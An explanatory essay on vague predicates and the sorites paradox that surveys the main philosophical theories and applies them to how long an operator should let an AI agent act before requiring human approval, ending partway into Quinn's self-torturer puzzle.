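# Vagueness, the sorites paradox and the gradual growth of AI risk

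## What makes a word vague, and how does the heap argument work?

A word is vague when there are cases to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall", "bald", "old" and "heap" are standard examples of what philosophers call vague predicates (a predicate is an expression that describes something). No particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek *soros*, "heap", relies on this lack of a sharp boundary. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap does not seem to turn it into one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and repeating the step appears to show that a million grains do not make a heap either.

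People reason the same way whenever they make a long run of small decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate makes, and on the unwelcome task that has to be done some day, though it never matters whether that day is today or tomorrow. Decisions about artificial intelligence can take this form too, because "safe enough" and "too autonomous" have no precise boundaries, and an AI system can gain abilities, or lose supervision, a little at a time.

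### Borderline cases, ignorance and ambiguity

The unclear cases are borderline cases, in which competent, informed speakers cannot settle whether the word applies. The speakers must be informed because some doubts come only from missing information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again would not help. But a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and see whether the result exceeds 30. If she is still in doubt, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. Her son is what the entry calls an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle the matter. In 1902 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce traced this kind of uncertainty to the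 speaker's indeterminate habits of language, not to ignorance.

The two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse when the subject is risk. If nobody knows how likely an AI system is to cause a serious accident in a given year, that is ordinary ignorance, which better tests can reduce. But even if everyone knew that the chance was exactly 1 in 40,000, they could still be unable to settle whether the system was "safe enough". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an everyday example, in which counting confirms that Mary has 11 siblings but it may remain unclear whether she has "many". Often both doubts are present. Someone who judges that Safia is tall is usually unsure both of her exact height and of how much height "tall" requires.

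People are not free to pick whichever word suits them in a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that an owner who concedes that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" also concedes that he does not know it is seaworthy. William James was less strict, and thought that people may believe beyond their evidence when a choice is forced and momentous. His view is more persuasive for private convictions than for the beliefs of an owner who is about to sell tickets.

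Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring of any age or a person who has not grown up, and a speaker can remove this ambiguity, but not the word's vagueness, by saying which she meant. If she merely intends "child" to mean anyone under eighteen, the English word does not come to mean that, and her listeners would take her to be adopting a special definition. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) makes the contrast exact by inventing meanings for "nice" as applied to numbers. The word is vague if its only rules are that numbers greater than 15 are nice and numbers less than 13 are not, because these rules are too few to classify 13, 14 or 15. It is ambiguous if it has two complete definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", because it then has one definition too many, and 15 is nice under the second but not the first.

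The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity because a vague word has many possible precise readings. But the readings of "tall" differ only slightly from one to the next ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the baseball equipment, are unrelated. A committee that disagrees over whether "safe" means safe for the user or safe for the public can fix the ambiguity in one sentence, but it will still have to decide how safe something must be to count as "safe".

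Some words are vague along several dimensions. "Intelligent" leaves open which abilities count and how much of each is enough. "Autonomous" seems similar because it might depend on how long a system acts alone, what it can affect, or whether anyone can undo its actions.

### Why safety decisions use vague words

Three terms recur in discussions of AI risk. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. A compute threshold is a cutoff on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. "Near" in the first definition is vague, and descriptions of abilities usually contain vague words like "significant" or "dangerous". The compute threshold is a number, but regulators use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity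 that stands in for what they actually care about.

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, regarded vagueness as a defect that a properly scientific language would lack. Wright (1976), in *Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox*, replies that many vague words would lose their point if someone gave them exact boundaries. It would be ridiculous, for example, to count grains to decide whether someone had obeyed the order "pour out a heap of sand here". General findings can also need vague words. Stress diseases may be more common in highly concentrated populations, but Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, doubts that this would stay true if "highly concentrated" had an exact numerical definition. Similarly, evidence might support the finding that AI agents do more damage when they run for long periods without supervision, but not support any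 particular number of minutes as the cutoff for "long".

Courts have long faced this trade-off. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* recounts an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. The law requires the state to prosecute defendants "within a reasonable time", and one day more or less does not seem to make a delay unreasonable. Yet somewhere in a long row of otherwise identical defendants, each prosecuted a day later than the last, a court will try one and dismiss the charges against the next. Endicott admits that this treats like cases differently and makes the law harder to predict. But he does not conclude that lawmakers should replace every vague phrase with a number, because a precise rule can also be arbitrary when it fails to track the reasons for having it. For example, a law that stopped every AI agent after 240 minutes would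 treat an agent that sorts holiday photographs the same as one that runs a hospital's servers.

Not every phrase containing "enough" produces a sorites paradox. Graff (2000) observes in *Shifting Sands* that one can't always tell from the words whether "are enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes" does. If a backup battery lasts exactly 90 minutes, "short enough to finish on the battery" has a precise boundary, but "safe enough" rarely comes with a number like that.

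### The argument in three forms

Ancient sources credit the paradox to Eubulides of Miletus, a fourth-century BC member of the Megarian school, which was known for its love of controversy. Diogenes Laertius lists the Sorites and the Bald Head among Eubulides' arguments in *Vitae philosophorum*, his lives of the Greek philosophers. Nobody knows what Eubulides wanted the puzzle for. The Sceptics later used it against the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

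A modern version of the argument uses minutes instead of grains. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer, such as by running code, changing files or sending messages. In this version, an operator lets an agent act for n minutes before a human must approve what it does next. The value of n can range from 1 to 10,080, the number of minutes in a week, while the agent, its task and its permissions stay the same. The argument assumes that one minute is acceptable and a week is not. For some real agents a week might be fine, and for others a minute might be too long, but the argument only needs an agent that meets both assumptions.

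No single extra minute seems to matter. An agent can delete a database in one minute, but an agent that has 240 minutes already has plenty of time to do that, and it is hard to see why adding a 241st would be unacceptable.

This gives a sorites series, an ordered row of cases, each barely different from the last, that runs from a clear instance of a word to a clear non-instance. The simplest form of the argument, the conditional form, goes through the row one step at a time:

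- 1 minute is acceptable.
- If 1 minute is acceptable, then 2 minutes are acceptable.
- If 2 minutes are acceptable, then 3 minutes are acceptable.
- And so on, up to: if 10,079 minutes are acceptable, then 10,080 minutes are acceptable.
- Therefore, 10,080 minutes are acceptable.

The argument has 10,079 "if" premises, and each seems plausible. Its only rule of inference is *modus ponens*, which lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q" and is among the rules logicians trust most.

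The induction form packs all the "if" premises into one. Write A(n) for "n minutes are acceptable":

- A(1).
- For every n from 1 to 10,079, if A(n), then A(n + 1).
- Therefore, A(n) for every n from 1 to 10,080.

The second line is the induction step, and one can attack it without going through the steps one by one. The logician George Boolos noticed that a general claim like this has absurd consequences as well as plausible ones. It implies that if one minute is acceptable then so is a week, which contradicts the stipulation. According to one explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it still sounds right because people hear it as a loose generalization like "people have ten toes", which is true even though some people have eleven. The induction step, however, allows no exceptions. This may explain a newcomer's mistake, but Boolos drilled his students in the strict reading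 and they still faced a paradox.

The reason is the line-drawing form:

- A(1).
- It is not the case that A(n) for every n.
- Therefore, there is some n such that A(n) and not A(n + 1).

Both premises are stipulated. Some durations are unacceptable, so there must be a shortest unacceptable one. It cannot be one minute, because one minute is acceptable. So the duration one minute shorter is acceptable, and a single minute makes the difference. In classical logic, rejecting the induction step is the same as accepting this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a predicament in which competent speakers apparently both must and must not draw a line. Most theorists think the paradox has a solution, though they disagree about whether the fault lies in a premise or in the logic. Some accept that a last acceptable minute exists and that nobody can find it.

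### Tolerance

The paradox requires tolerance, and borderline cases alone do not generate it. In Fine's vague version of "nice", for example, 15 is undecided and 16 is nice, with an abrupt change between them. Wright calls a predicate tolerant when some amount of change along the relevant dimension is too small ever to affect how justly the predicate applies. Under the tolerance principle for a word, if the word applies to one case, it applies to any case that differs only slightly.

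Wright gives different reasons for believing this of different words. People apply "heap" after a casual look, so a change too small to notice that way should not affect whether the word applies. Whether someone is a child affects their rights and duties. Nobody passes from childhood to adolescence between one heartbeat and the next, and Wright thinks it irrational and unfair, other things being equal, to base large differences in rights and duties on tiny differences in maturity. When people have to do so anyway, as with the right to vote, they feel a sense of injustice. "Acceptable", said of the agent's minutes, seems closer to "child" than to "heap". Anyone with a clock can tell 240 minutes from 241, but a line between them feels wrong because permission or prohibition would depend on such a small difference.

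Wright himself states a good objection to tolerance. Two neighbouring states might agree to have a border without agreeing where to put it. No single pace towards the other country would then be the one that takes a traveller across, but it does not follow that every pace leaves him in the country where he started. Likewise, the claim that nobody can say which step is decisive is weaker than the claim that no step changes whether the word applies, and only the stronger claim leads to the paradox.

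Wright argues that this reply is unavailable to anyone who believes that using a language is following rules, and that speakers can discover those rules by reflecting on how they use and teach their words. On that view, the reasons for tolerance show that the rules for "child" forbid drawing a line anywhere. But then the rules are contradictory, even though people use the word consistently enough to communicate. Wright concludes that this view of language is incoherent. Readers who never held it can keep the border analogy. I think most safety committees are in that position, so if they cannot name the decisive minute, it doesn't follow that there isn't one.

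### The argument runs both ways

The argument also works in reverse. Letting the agent act alone for a week is not acceptable. If a week is not acceptable, neither is a week less one minute, and so on down to a single minute. So the agent may never act alone.

This argument uses the same 10,079 conditionals as the first and changes only the starting point, because "if 240 minutes are acceptable, so are 241" is logically equivalent to "if 241 minutes are not acceptable, neither are 240". If someone relies on these conditionals to show that everything is safe enough, an opponent can use them to show that nothing is.

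People also use the heap argument to argue for restrictions. Asgeirsson discusses an argument against abortion which says that if abortion is permissible at some moment after conception, it is permissible a moment later, and so on until just before birth. Since it is not permissible then, the argument concludes that it was not permissible at the first moment either. Asgeirsson objects that keeping tolerance and rejecting the first premise proves far too much, because the same method would show that nothing is permissible. Slippery slope arguments can still be respectable when they rest on evidence about what people are likely to do next, rather than on the heap argument. For example, "An operator who gets used to 240 minutes will soon ask for 300" is a prediction about behavior that may be true.

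### The forced march

Someone presented with an argument can decline to endorse its premises, but a forced march removes that option. In the usual set-up, described in *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence* (Åkerman, 2013), a competent speaker goes through a sorites series and must judge every item in turn, saying either "this is P" or "this is not P". The paper credits the term to the philosopher Terence Horgan. Eubulides may have had something similar in mind, since Diogenes Laertius says that Eubulides's arguments took the form of questions.

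With the agent, the questions would be "Is one minute acceptable?", "Are two?", and so on. A person who keeps saying yes ends up approving a week. If she switches to no between 240 and 241 minutes, she will have little to say when asked why the extra minute was so bad. Philosophers generally assume that she would switch somewhere, and that she would switch at a different place if she repeated the series from another starting point or in the other direction. Psychologists have also tried the procedure on people.

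Åkerman notes that one could allow more than two answers. For many practical purposes, that only postpones the difficulty. Reasons for using a word can weaken gradually, but Wright observes that a speaker faced with a case can only apply the word or withhold it. The agent's operator can say that 241 minutes are slightly less acceptable than 240, but the software will still either stop the agent after minute 240 or let it continue.

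## Is there a sharp boundary that we cannot find?

The operator's software has a last permitted minute because someone has to enter a number. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also a last acceptable minute, and their answers depend on which part of the heap argument they give up. Most theorists reject the tolerance premise (if n minutes are acceptable, so are n + 1), some change the logic, and a few accept a version of the conclusion.

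A solution needs to do more than reject a premise. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, compares the heap with an easier puzzle. Suppose that for any property, someone could take care of exactly the people who have it. Then Kind Kate could take care of exactly those who do not take care of themselves, so she takes care of herself if and only if she doesn't. This puzzle refutes the general principle by identifying the case where it fails. The heap argument shows that tolerance fails somewhere but doesn't show where. So a solution should also explain why people can't find the failing step, and why they believed in tolerance to begin with.

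### A last acceptable minute that nobody can know

Epistemicists accept the line-drawing argument as it stands. They hold that there is a last acceptable minute, that exactly one of the 10,079 conditionals is false, and that vagueness is our ignorance of which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sorites entry lists the Stoic Chrysippus among the view's holders. Its best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. The view's main attraction is that it leaves logic unchanged, with every statement either true or false.

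Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, thinks the epistemic view would look little better than a superstition without the explanations that Williamson and Sorensen have tried to supply. But he credits it with reminding us that when speakers hesitate over whether, say, 270 minutes are acceptable, we observe only their hesitation, and the claim that the meaning of "acceptable" is indeterminate is already a theory about it.

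Williamson's explanation begins with inexact knowledge. Someone looking around a crowded stadium can know that it contains more than a thousand people, but not that it contains exactly 20,000. If she guesses 20,000 and is right, she is lucky, because she would have made the same guess with one more person in the stands. Knowledge therefore needs a margin for error. In the agent's case, if someone knows that n minutes are acceptable, then n + 1 minutes are also acceptable.

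Now let L be the last acceptable minute.

- L minutes are acceptable, and L + 1 minutes are not.
- Suppose someone knows that L minutes are acceptable.
- By the margin-for-error principle, L + 1 minutes are then acceptable, which contradicts the first line.
- So nobody knows that L minutes are acceptable, and nobody can know that L is the last acceptable minute.

A matching principle for "not acceptable" hides the boundary from the other side. The derivation works equally well whether L is 75 or 460.

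The margin principle closely resembles tolerance but does not generate a paradox. If someone *knows* that 240 minutes are acceptable, the principle implies that 241 are acceptable, but not that anyone knows this. Another step, to 242, would require that knowledge.

Epistemicists can also explain why each conditional seems true. Suppose every duration from 60 to 480 minutes is an equally good candidate for L. Each of the 421 candidates then has about a 0.24 per cent chance of being the last acceptable minute. Treating that chance as zero is harmless for one candidate, but doing so for all 421 is inconsistent, because one of them must be L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness illustrates this with bets. Someone who bets against every candidate must lose one bet, and the bookmaker can demand payment without saying which.

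Most people find it hard to believe that anything could have put the line at one minute rather than the next. Nature didn't put it there, and no one chose it. Williamson answers that speakers' use of the word fixes the line, but in a way that is as hard to trace as long-range weather. Critics reply that nobody could recognise the rule connecting use to boundaries even if they found it, because the only test would be whether it gave the right boundaries.

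The objection is harder to answer when use is balanced. Suppose competent people are exactly as reluctant to say that 270 minutes are acceptable as to deny it. Williamson replies that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because a statement is false when nothing makes it true. So "270 minutes are acceptable" would be false. But if the operator had asked whether 270 minutes were "too long", the same reasoning would seem to make "270 minutes are too long" false, and 270 minutes would then be acceptable. An epistemicist needs some reason to treat either "acceptable" or "too long" as the basic term.

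Other philosophers doubt the explanation of our ignorance. For a vague word, the relevant luck is partly linguistic. If people had used "acceptable" a little differently, the line would have been elsewhere and the operator would have believed the same thing. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns argue that knowledge does not require safety against this kind of luck, and describe cases in which people have knowledge without it. They add that even if knowledge did require such safety, that would not make the cutoffs unknowable.

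Sorensen argues instead that a borderline statement has a truth value but nothing in the world makes it true or false, so there is nothing for an inquirer to find. Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, replies that Sorensen's criticism of the margin account targets the wrong margin principles, and he also criticises Sorensen's alternative. Even philosophers who accept that the last minute exists therefore disagree about why we cannot find it.

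### Every admissible cutoff at once

Supervaluationists think that the meaning of "acceptable" is unfinished, and that we could complete it in many ways without misusing the word. Fine calls a statement true if it is true under every admissible way of making the language completely precise, false if it is false under all of them, and neither otherwise.

If every whole minute from 60 to 480 is an admissible cutoff, meaning the last acceptable minute, then "acceptable" has 421 precise versions.

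| Statement | Cutoffs that make it true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes are acceptable | all 421 | true |
| 240 minutes are acceptable | 241 (those from 240 up) | neither |
| If 240 minutes are acceptable, so are 241 | 420 (all except 240) | neither |
| For every n, if n minutes are acceptable, so are n + 1 | none | false |
| Some minute is the last acceptable one | all 421 | true |
| Minute 240 is the last acceptable one | 1 | neither |

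"Some minute is the last acceptable one" is true because it holds on all 421 cutoffs. But the last acceptable minute is different on each cutoff, so it is not true of any particular minute that it is the last. The tolerance premise is false, even though no single instance of it is false.

To many people this sounds like a trick, because if it is true that some minute is the last, they expect the question "which one?" to have an answer. Supervaluationists distinguish "it is true that some minute is the last" from "there is some minute of which it is true that it is the last", and only the second would give the word a sharp boundary. Fine compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John went to the river bank but not to the bank that keeps his money. "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", but neither half is true on both. Rosanna Keefe, another supervaluationist,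 defends the theory more pragmatically. She concedes its results are odd but thinks it does better overall than its rivals.

The theory is less successful at explaining why tolerance is tempting. Fine suggests that it tempts us partly because the step at which it fails seems arbitrary. Graff replies that arbitrariness doesn't normally mislead people like this. If I keep tugging your ear, you will eventually get angry. It may be arbitrary which tug does it, but nobody concludes that I can keep tugging forever without making you angry.

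Fine's account also loses a rule of classical logic once the language contains the word "definitely". In classical logic, whenever B follows from A, "if A, then B" is a logical truth. On Fine's account, if "270 minutes are acceptable" is true, it follows that they are definitely acceptable. But the conditional "if 270 minutes are acceptable, they are definitely acceptable" is not true. On the cutoff of 300, for example, 270 minutes are acceptable, but not definitely, since they are unacceptable on the cutoff of 200. Fine keeps classical logic for statements without "definitely", but Williamson has used the loss of this rule as an objection to the theory.

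Subvaluationism, the mirror image of the theory, counts a statement as true if it is true on *at least one* admissible cutoff. All the conditionals are then true, but modus ponens is invalid. "480 minutes are acceptable" is true because of the highest cutoff. "If 480 minutes are acceptable, so are 481" is true because its "if" part is false on all the lower cutoffs. But "481 minutes are acceptable" is not true on any cutoff. Subvaluationism also counts both "240 minutes are acceptable" and "240 minutes are not acceptable" as true, so it gives little help to someone who must decide whether to stop the agent.

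### Refusing to infer that the line exists

In 1983 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a solution that seemed to borrow from intuitionism, a school of mathematics that does not accept that something exists merely because its non-existence would be contradictory. An intuitionist can deny that every extra minute is harmless without concluding that some particular minute does the harm, because that conclusion relies on cancelling a double negation, which intuitionists don't allow in general. But intuitionists have their own version of the principle that a set of numbers has a least member, and the paradox may start again from there.

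Dean and Sanders have recently applied this kind of caution to a version of the paradox in which time is continuous, with no separate steps. By a standard property of the real numbers, there is a duration b such that every shorter duration is acceptable and every longer one is not. The paradox also assumes a continuous form of tolerance, on which whatever holds right up to a limit also holds at the limit. It follows that b is both acceptable, because all shorter durations are, and unacceptable, because all longer ones are.

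Dean and Sanders (2025) show in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics* that this argument depends on the non-constructive assumption that such bounds always exist. If one works only with what can be computed, there may be a gap where the boundary would have been. This is a new way to resist the continuous argument, but it helps less when an operator counts an agent's time in whole minutes, because the measurement theorem they find underlying the step-by-step version is provable even in their weak base system.

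### Acceptability by degrees

Many people's first reaction to the paradox is that acceptability fades. Degree theorists apply this idea to truth itself, giving statements values from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose "n minutes are acceptable" has the value 1 up to 60 minutes and falls evenly to 0 at 480. Between those points its value is 1 − (n − 60)/420. At 240 minutes the value is about 0.571, at 241 about 0.569, and at 270 exactly 0.5.

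In the logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional is completely true if its second part is at least as true as its first. Otherwise its value is 1 minus the drop from the first part to the second. Each extra minute between 60 and 480 lowers acceptability by 1/420, so each of those 420 conditionals has the value

1 − 1/420 ≈ 0.998.

All the other conditionals have the value 1. This explains rather well why one can check each premise and find nothing wrong with it.

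The losses add up with each use of modus ponens. If "A" has the value a and "if A, then B" has the value c, then B is only guaranteed a value of a + c − 1. Starting at 60 minutes, the guaranteed value falls by 1/420 at every step. It is 0.9 at 102 minutes, after 42 steps, then 0.5 at 270 minutes and 0 at 480. The conclusion is completely false even though the general tolerance premise, which takes the value of its least true instance, is about 0.998 true.

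Degree theorists disagree about whether to call this argument valid. If validity means that completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion, the argument is valid, but some of its premises are slightly less than completely true. Kenton Machina instead requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise, and on that definition the argument is invalid.

Fine objects to how such theories combine statements. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. The same problem arises with the agent's minutes. "271 minutes are acceptable, but 270 are not" is absurd, yet its first half has a value just under 0.5 and its second half a value of 0.5. The usual rule gives a conjunction the lower of its parts' values, so the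 absurd statement comes out about half true. On Fine's theory it is false, because no admissible cutoff allows the longer run and forbids the shorter.

Changing the rule for "and" does not help if the new rule still depends only on the two values. Łukasiewicz logic has a stricter "and", which adds the values and subtracts 1. It gives the absurd statement 0, but it also gives 0 to "270 minutes are acceptable and 270 minutes are acceptable", which only repeats a half-true statement. Dorothy Edgington instead drops the assumption that the values of the parts determine the value of the whole. Her degrees behave more like probabilities, and she keeps classical logic. One could picture such a degree as the share of the 421 cutoffs on which a statement is true. "240 minutes are acceptable" would then score 241/421, or about 0.57, and the absurd statement would score 0. This seems the better version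 of the idea, though it is much closer to supervaluationism.

Another objection to the numbers is that nobody has a reason to give 240 minutes the value 0.571 rather than 0.58. The theory also replaces one suspicious boundary with a great many, and Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's vagueness entry suggests that degree theorists can reply that although a straight line is a bad model of a circle, polygons become better models as they gain sides. If that is right, the figure 0.998 is a feature of the model, and no operator should expect to measure it.

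### Boundaries that move

Contextualists explain the appeal of tolerance by how the context changes as someone works through the series. In Hans Kamp's 1981 theory, the context is the set of statements a speaker has already accepted. When she considers "if 240 minutes are acceptable, so are 241", she adds the first half to the context before judging the second. With 240 already accepted, refusing 241 would be odd, so the conditional is true. The other conditionals in the series are each true in their own contexts for the same reason. But adding the general tolerance premise would make the context inconsistent, so Kamp counts that premise as false even though all its instances are true. He therefore doesn't have to explain away the appeal of any single step, but his theory requires "every" to mean something slightly different from what it normally does.

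Diana Raffman's 1994 theory concerns the moment when a speaker switches answers. Suppose the operator says yes to 240 minutes and no to 241. Raffman hypothesizes that the operator, if asked again about 240, would now say no to that too, and probably to some shorter durations. So she never puts 240 and 241 in different categories at the same time. Her earlier yes and her present no belong to different contexts, and she has changed her answer without drawing a boundary between the two durations.

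This is believable as psychology, but critics object that the paradox is about durations, not anyone's change of mind. The 10,079 conditionals would be just as puzzling if nobody had ever gone through them. One reply is that what counts as a "small" difference between neighbours is already partly psychological, though this is more convincing for shades of colour than for minutes on a clock.

Jason Stanley raised a grammatical objection to contextualists who think vague words work like "now" or "here". In "Jack is tired now, and Jill is too", both must be tired at the same time. In the same way, "acceptable" should keep one meaning throughout "if 240 minutes are acceptable, then 241 are too, and if 241 are, then 242 are", so a shift of context can't explain the paradox. Raffman answered that vague words don't work like "now". "That elephant is big, and so is that flea" makes sense, although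 the flea is not big by the standard for elephants.

Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, combines a moving boundary with classical logic. On Graff's account, "expensive" means "costs significantly more than the norm", and what counts as significant depends on the speaker's interests, including an interest in not wasting effort on tiny distinctions. If someone is choosing a cherry tree for the yard and two trees are almost the same height, treating one as tall enough and the other as too short would take more effort than it is worth. So the two trees count as the same for present purposes, especially while the buyer is comparing them.

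Applied to the agent, this means that when the operator compares 240 minutes with 241, the two are equally acceptable and the boundary is somewhere else. If she then looks for it between 300 and 301, it will have moved again. There is always a boundary, but it is never between the two values she is comparing. This would answer both of Graff's questions, why we fail to find the step and why tolerance is attractive. But the account works only if the interest in saving effort always outweighs the operator's other interests. It is not obvious that it would for an operator whose whole purpose was to find the last acceptable minute, and who didn't mind how long it took.

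In *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, Tzouvaras (2026) proposes that the verdict changes while the observer is not watching. On this account, an object changes imperceptibly if an observer who watches it at two successive moments always gives the same verdict at both. An observer who never stopped watching could therefore never change her verdict. Real observers do stop, and the verdict can change across a "watching gap", during which the statement is neither true nor false for that observer. This fits an operator who checks the agent's log after 200 minutes and next after 300. It is less helpful for a forced march, in which she must give a verdict on each minute in turn, unless one assumes that her attention lapses along the way. Like Raffman's early theory, it explains how the verdict changes but not which durations are acceptable.

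### Many permitted stopping places

Raffman later gave up the idea that vagueness is a matter of context. In *Unruly Words* (2014), she holds that a vague word has many permissible stopping places even when the context is completely fixed. If the context is ballerinas in a particular year, a competent speaker going down through a series of ages may stop applying "old" at 33, 32 or 31 and a half. Each choice is arbitrary, and none makes the others mistaken. On this view, one operator could stop at 180 minutes and another at 240 without disagreeing about the agent or making an error.

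Each permitted way of using the word has a last item to which it applies, so the tolerance premise is false on every one of them. Raffman thinks people accept the premise because they confuse the true claim that any stop between neighbouring cases is *arbitrary* with the false claim, which the paradox requires, that any such stop is *impermissible*. This distinction is useful to anyone who has to set a limit. An operator whose limit is 240 minutes can admit that she has no reason to prefer it to 241 without admitting that she has misused the word "acceptable".

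The theory resembles supervaluationism, but Raffman has no notion of super-truth. "240 minutes are acceptable" is true relative to some ways of using "acceptable" and false relative to others, and she thinks ordinary truth is nothing more than this relative truth. Åkerman, in his review of *Unruly Words*, doubts that this gives her the classical theory she wants. If the word's meaning does not single out one of the permitted uses, it gives a borderline statement several truth values instead of a single classical one, and there is no answer to whether 240 minutes are acceptable independently of a particular use. An operator may not mind this, provided that nobody expects the limit she sets to answer that question.

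Ruth Chang thinks that an arbitrary stipulation can settle a borderline case. Zeller, in *Against Metaphysics by Fiat*, argues that it can't, because a borderline case involves competing similarities. On his view, setting the timer to 240 minutes decides when the software stops, but 241 minutes is still as borderline as it was before.

### The edges of the borderline zone

The figures of 60 and 480 minutes have made the examples easy to calculate, but they are suspicious. If 60 minutes are definitely acceptable and 61 are borderline, then a single minute makes a difference after all. Dusk has the same problem, since it is unclear exactly when day ends and also unclear exactly when this starts to be unclear. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

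Borderline cases of borderline cases are most awkward for theories that add a third category. An operator who sorts durations into "acceptable", "unclear" and "unacceptable" has replaced one sharp line with two, and an "almost unclear" category would add more. The supervaluationist's list of admissible cutoffs has the same problem, as does the degree theorist's first value below 1. Fine accepts that "admissible" is itself vague, and develops the logic of "definitely" to allow for borderline cases of borderline cases. If Herbert is borderline bald and James has a few hairs fewer, James may be on the border between bald and borderline bald. Sainsbury is more radical. He thinks that vague words classify without setting any boundaries, and compares them to magnetic poles that attract things rather than pigeonholes that contain them.

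Epistemicists can derive the fading from repeated margins for error. Suppose, only for illustration, that the last acceptable minute is 300 and that the margin is ten minutes at every level. Then nobody can know that a duration is acceptable if it is longer than 290 minutes. Knowing that one knows this requires a second margin, which lowers the limit to 280. After thirty levels the limit is zero, which rules out even a one-minute run. A person can therefore know that a short run is acceptable without having every further level of knowledge about it. This account still requires a sharp boundary, and it does not make that boundary any easier to believe in.

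Raffman and Wright think the whole problem may be an illusion, since ordinary speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Those who think the problem is real reply that people rarely say "a million million" either, yet the phrase makes sense. Raffman also defines a borderline case by contrast with a rival word, so anything between blue and green that is neither is borderline. This rules out borderline borderline cases, because nothing is left between the blue items and the borderline ones. However, she adds that the boundaries of each permitted range of uses also vary from one permitted use to another, so her theory still contains the fuzziness under another name.

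### Words that apply to nothing

Peter Unger, in his nihilist period, and Samuel Wheeler kept classical logic and accepted the arguments that vague words apply to nothing. On their view, there are no heaps or bald people, and no duration is acceptable. They can't accept the sorites in both directions, because every duration would then be both acceptable and not acceptable. So they reject the seemingly obvious premise that one minute is acceptable.

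Nihilism doesn't imply that the agent is dangerous, since "dangerous" is also vague and so would apply to nothing. Unger admitted that it is useful to talk *as if* there were children and heaps. But the same paradox arises for "useful", because it is presumably useful to talk as if one minute were acceptable and not useful to talk as if a week were, yet one extra minute never seems to make the difference.

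### What is left of tolerance

These theorists disagree about truth and logic, but hardly any of them accept the unrestricted principle that leads to the paradox, that an extra minute can never matter. Some keep a limited form of tolerance. For Graff, it holds between cases that someone is actively comparing, and for Kamp, each instance holds in its own context. On the strict-tolerant account, discussed again with the experiments on colour naming, the principle holds but its instances cannot be chained together.

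None of these theories offers a way to discover a natural cutoff. Epistemicists argue that a cutoff exists but is unknowable, and on Graff's theory the cutoff moves whenever someone looks for it. The other theories do not posit a uniquely correct cutoff. Almost every theory therefore predicts that an operator will fail to find the minute at which an agent's run goes from acceptable to unacceptable, so her failure is no evidence that the agent may run for a week.

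## Why can every step be reasonable when the whole series is not?

An operator who cannot find the last acceptable minute still has to decide whether to grant a request for one more. If the extra minute brings a clear benefit and no harm she can detect, granting it seems sensible, and it will seem just as sensible next time. This is a problem about what to choose, and it can arise even for someone who doesn't care which durations count as "acceptable".

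The standard example comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* by the American philosopher Warren Quinn, published in 1990 and reprinted in his collected essays in 1994. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference. Each week he may first try out and compare different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays put or moves up one setting and receives $10,000. Once he has moved up, he can never go back.

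Every week he has the same reason to advance, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After 1,000 weeks, a little over 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all up to return to 0.

His preferences form a cycle. He prefers setting 1 with $10,000 to setting 0 with nothing, setting 2 with $20,000 to setting 1 with $10,000, and so on to the top of the dial, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. His preferences are therefore not transitive, since transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Standard decision theory requires transitive preferences, partly because other people can exploit someone whose preferences are not. If the experimenters offered to return him to 0 for all his winnings and a small fee, he would accept, and he would then have the same reason as before to start turning the dial.

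Simple arithmetic shows how strange this is. Suppose each setting n, together with the money that comes with it, has an overall value V(n). Then

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)].

If every step increases value, the total change is positive too. So if setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, at least one step made things worse. Someone who says that all 1,000 steps were improvements and that the result is a disaster must deny that both judgments use a single scale of value. The alternative is to keep the single scale and accept that some steps were bad, even though the man felt nothing at the time.

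### Choosing where to stop before starting

Quinn thinks the man's preferences are understandable and that the cycle is real. He advises the man to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. The man can choose one because the weekly trials let him compare settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50 and 100, and pick the best of those.

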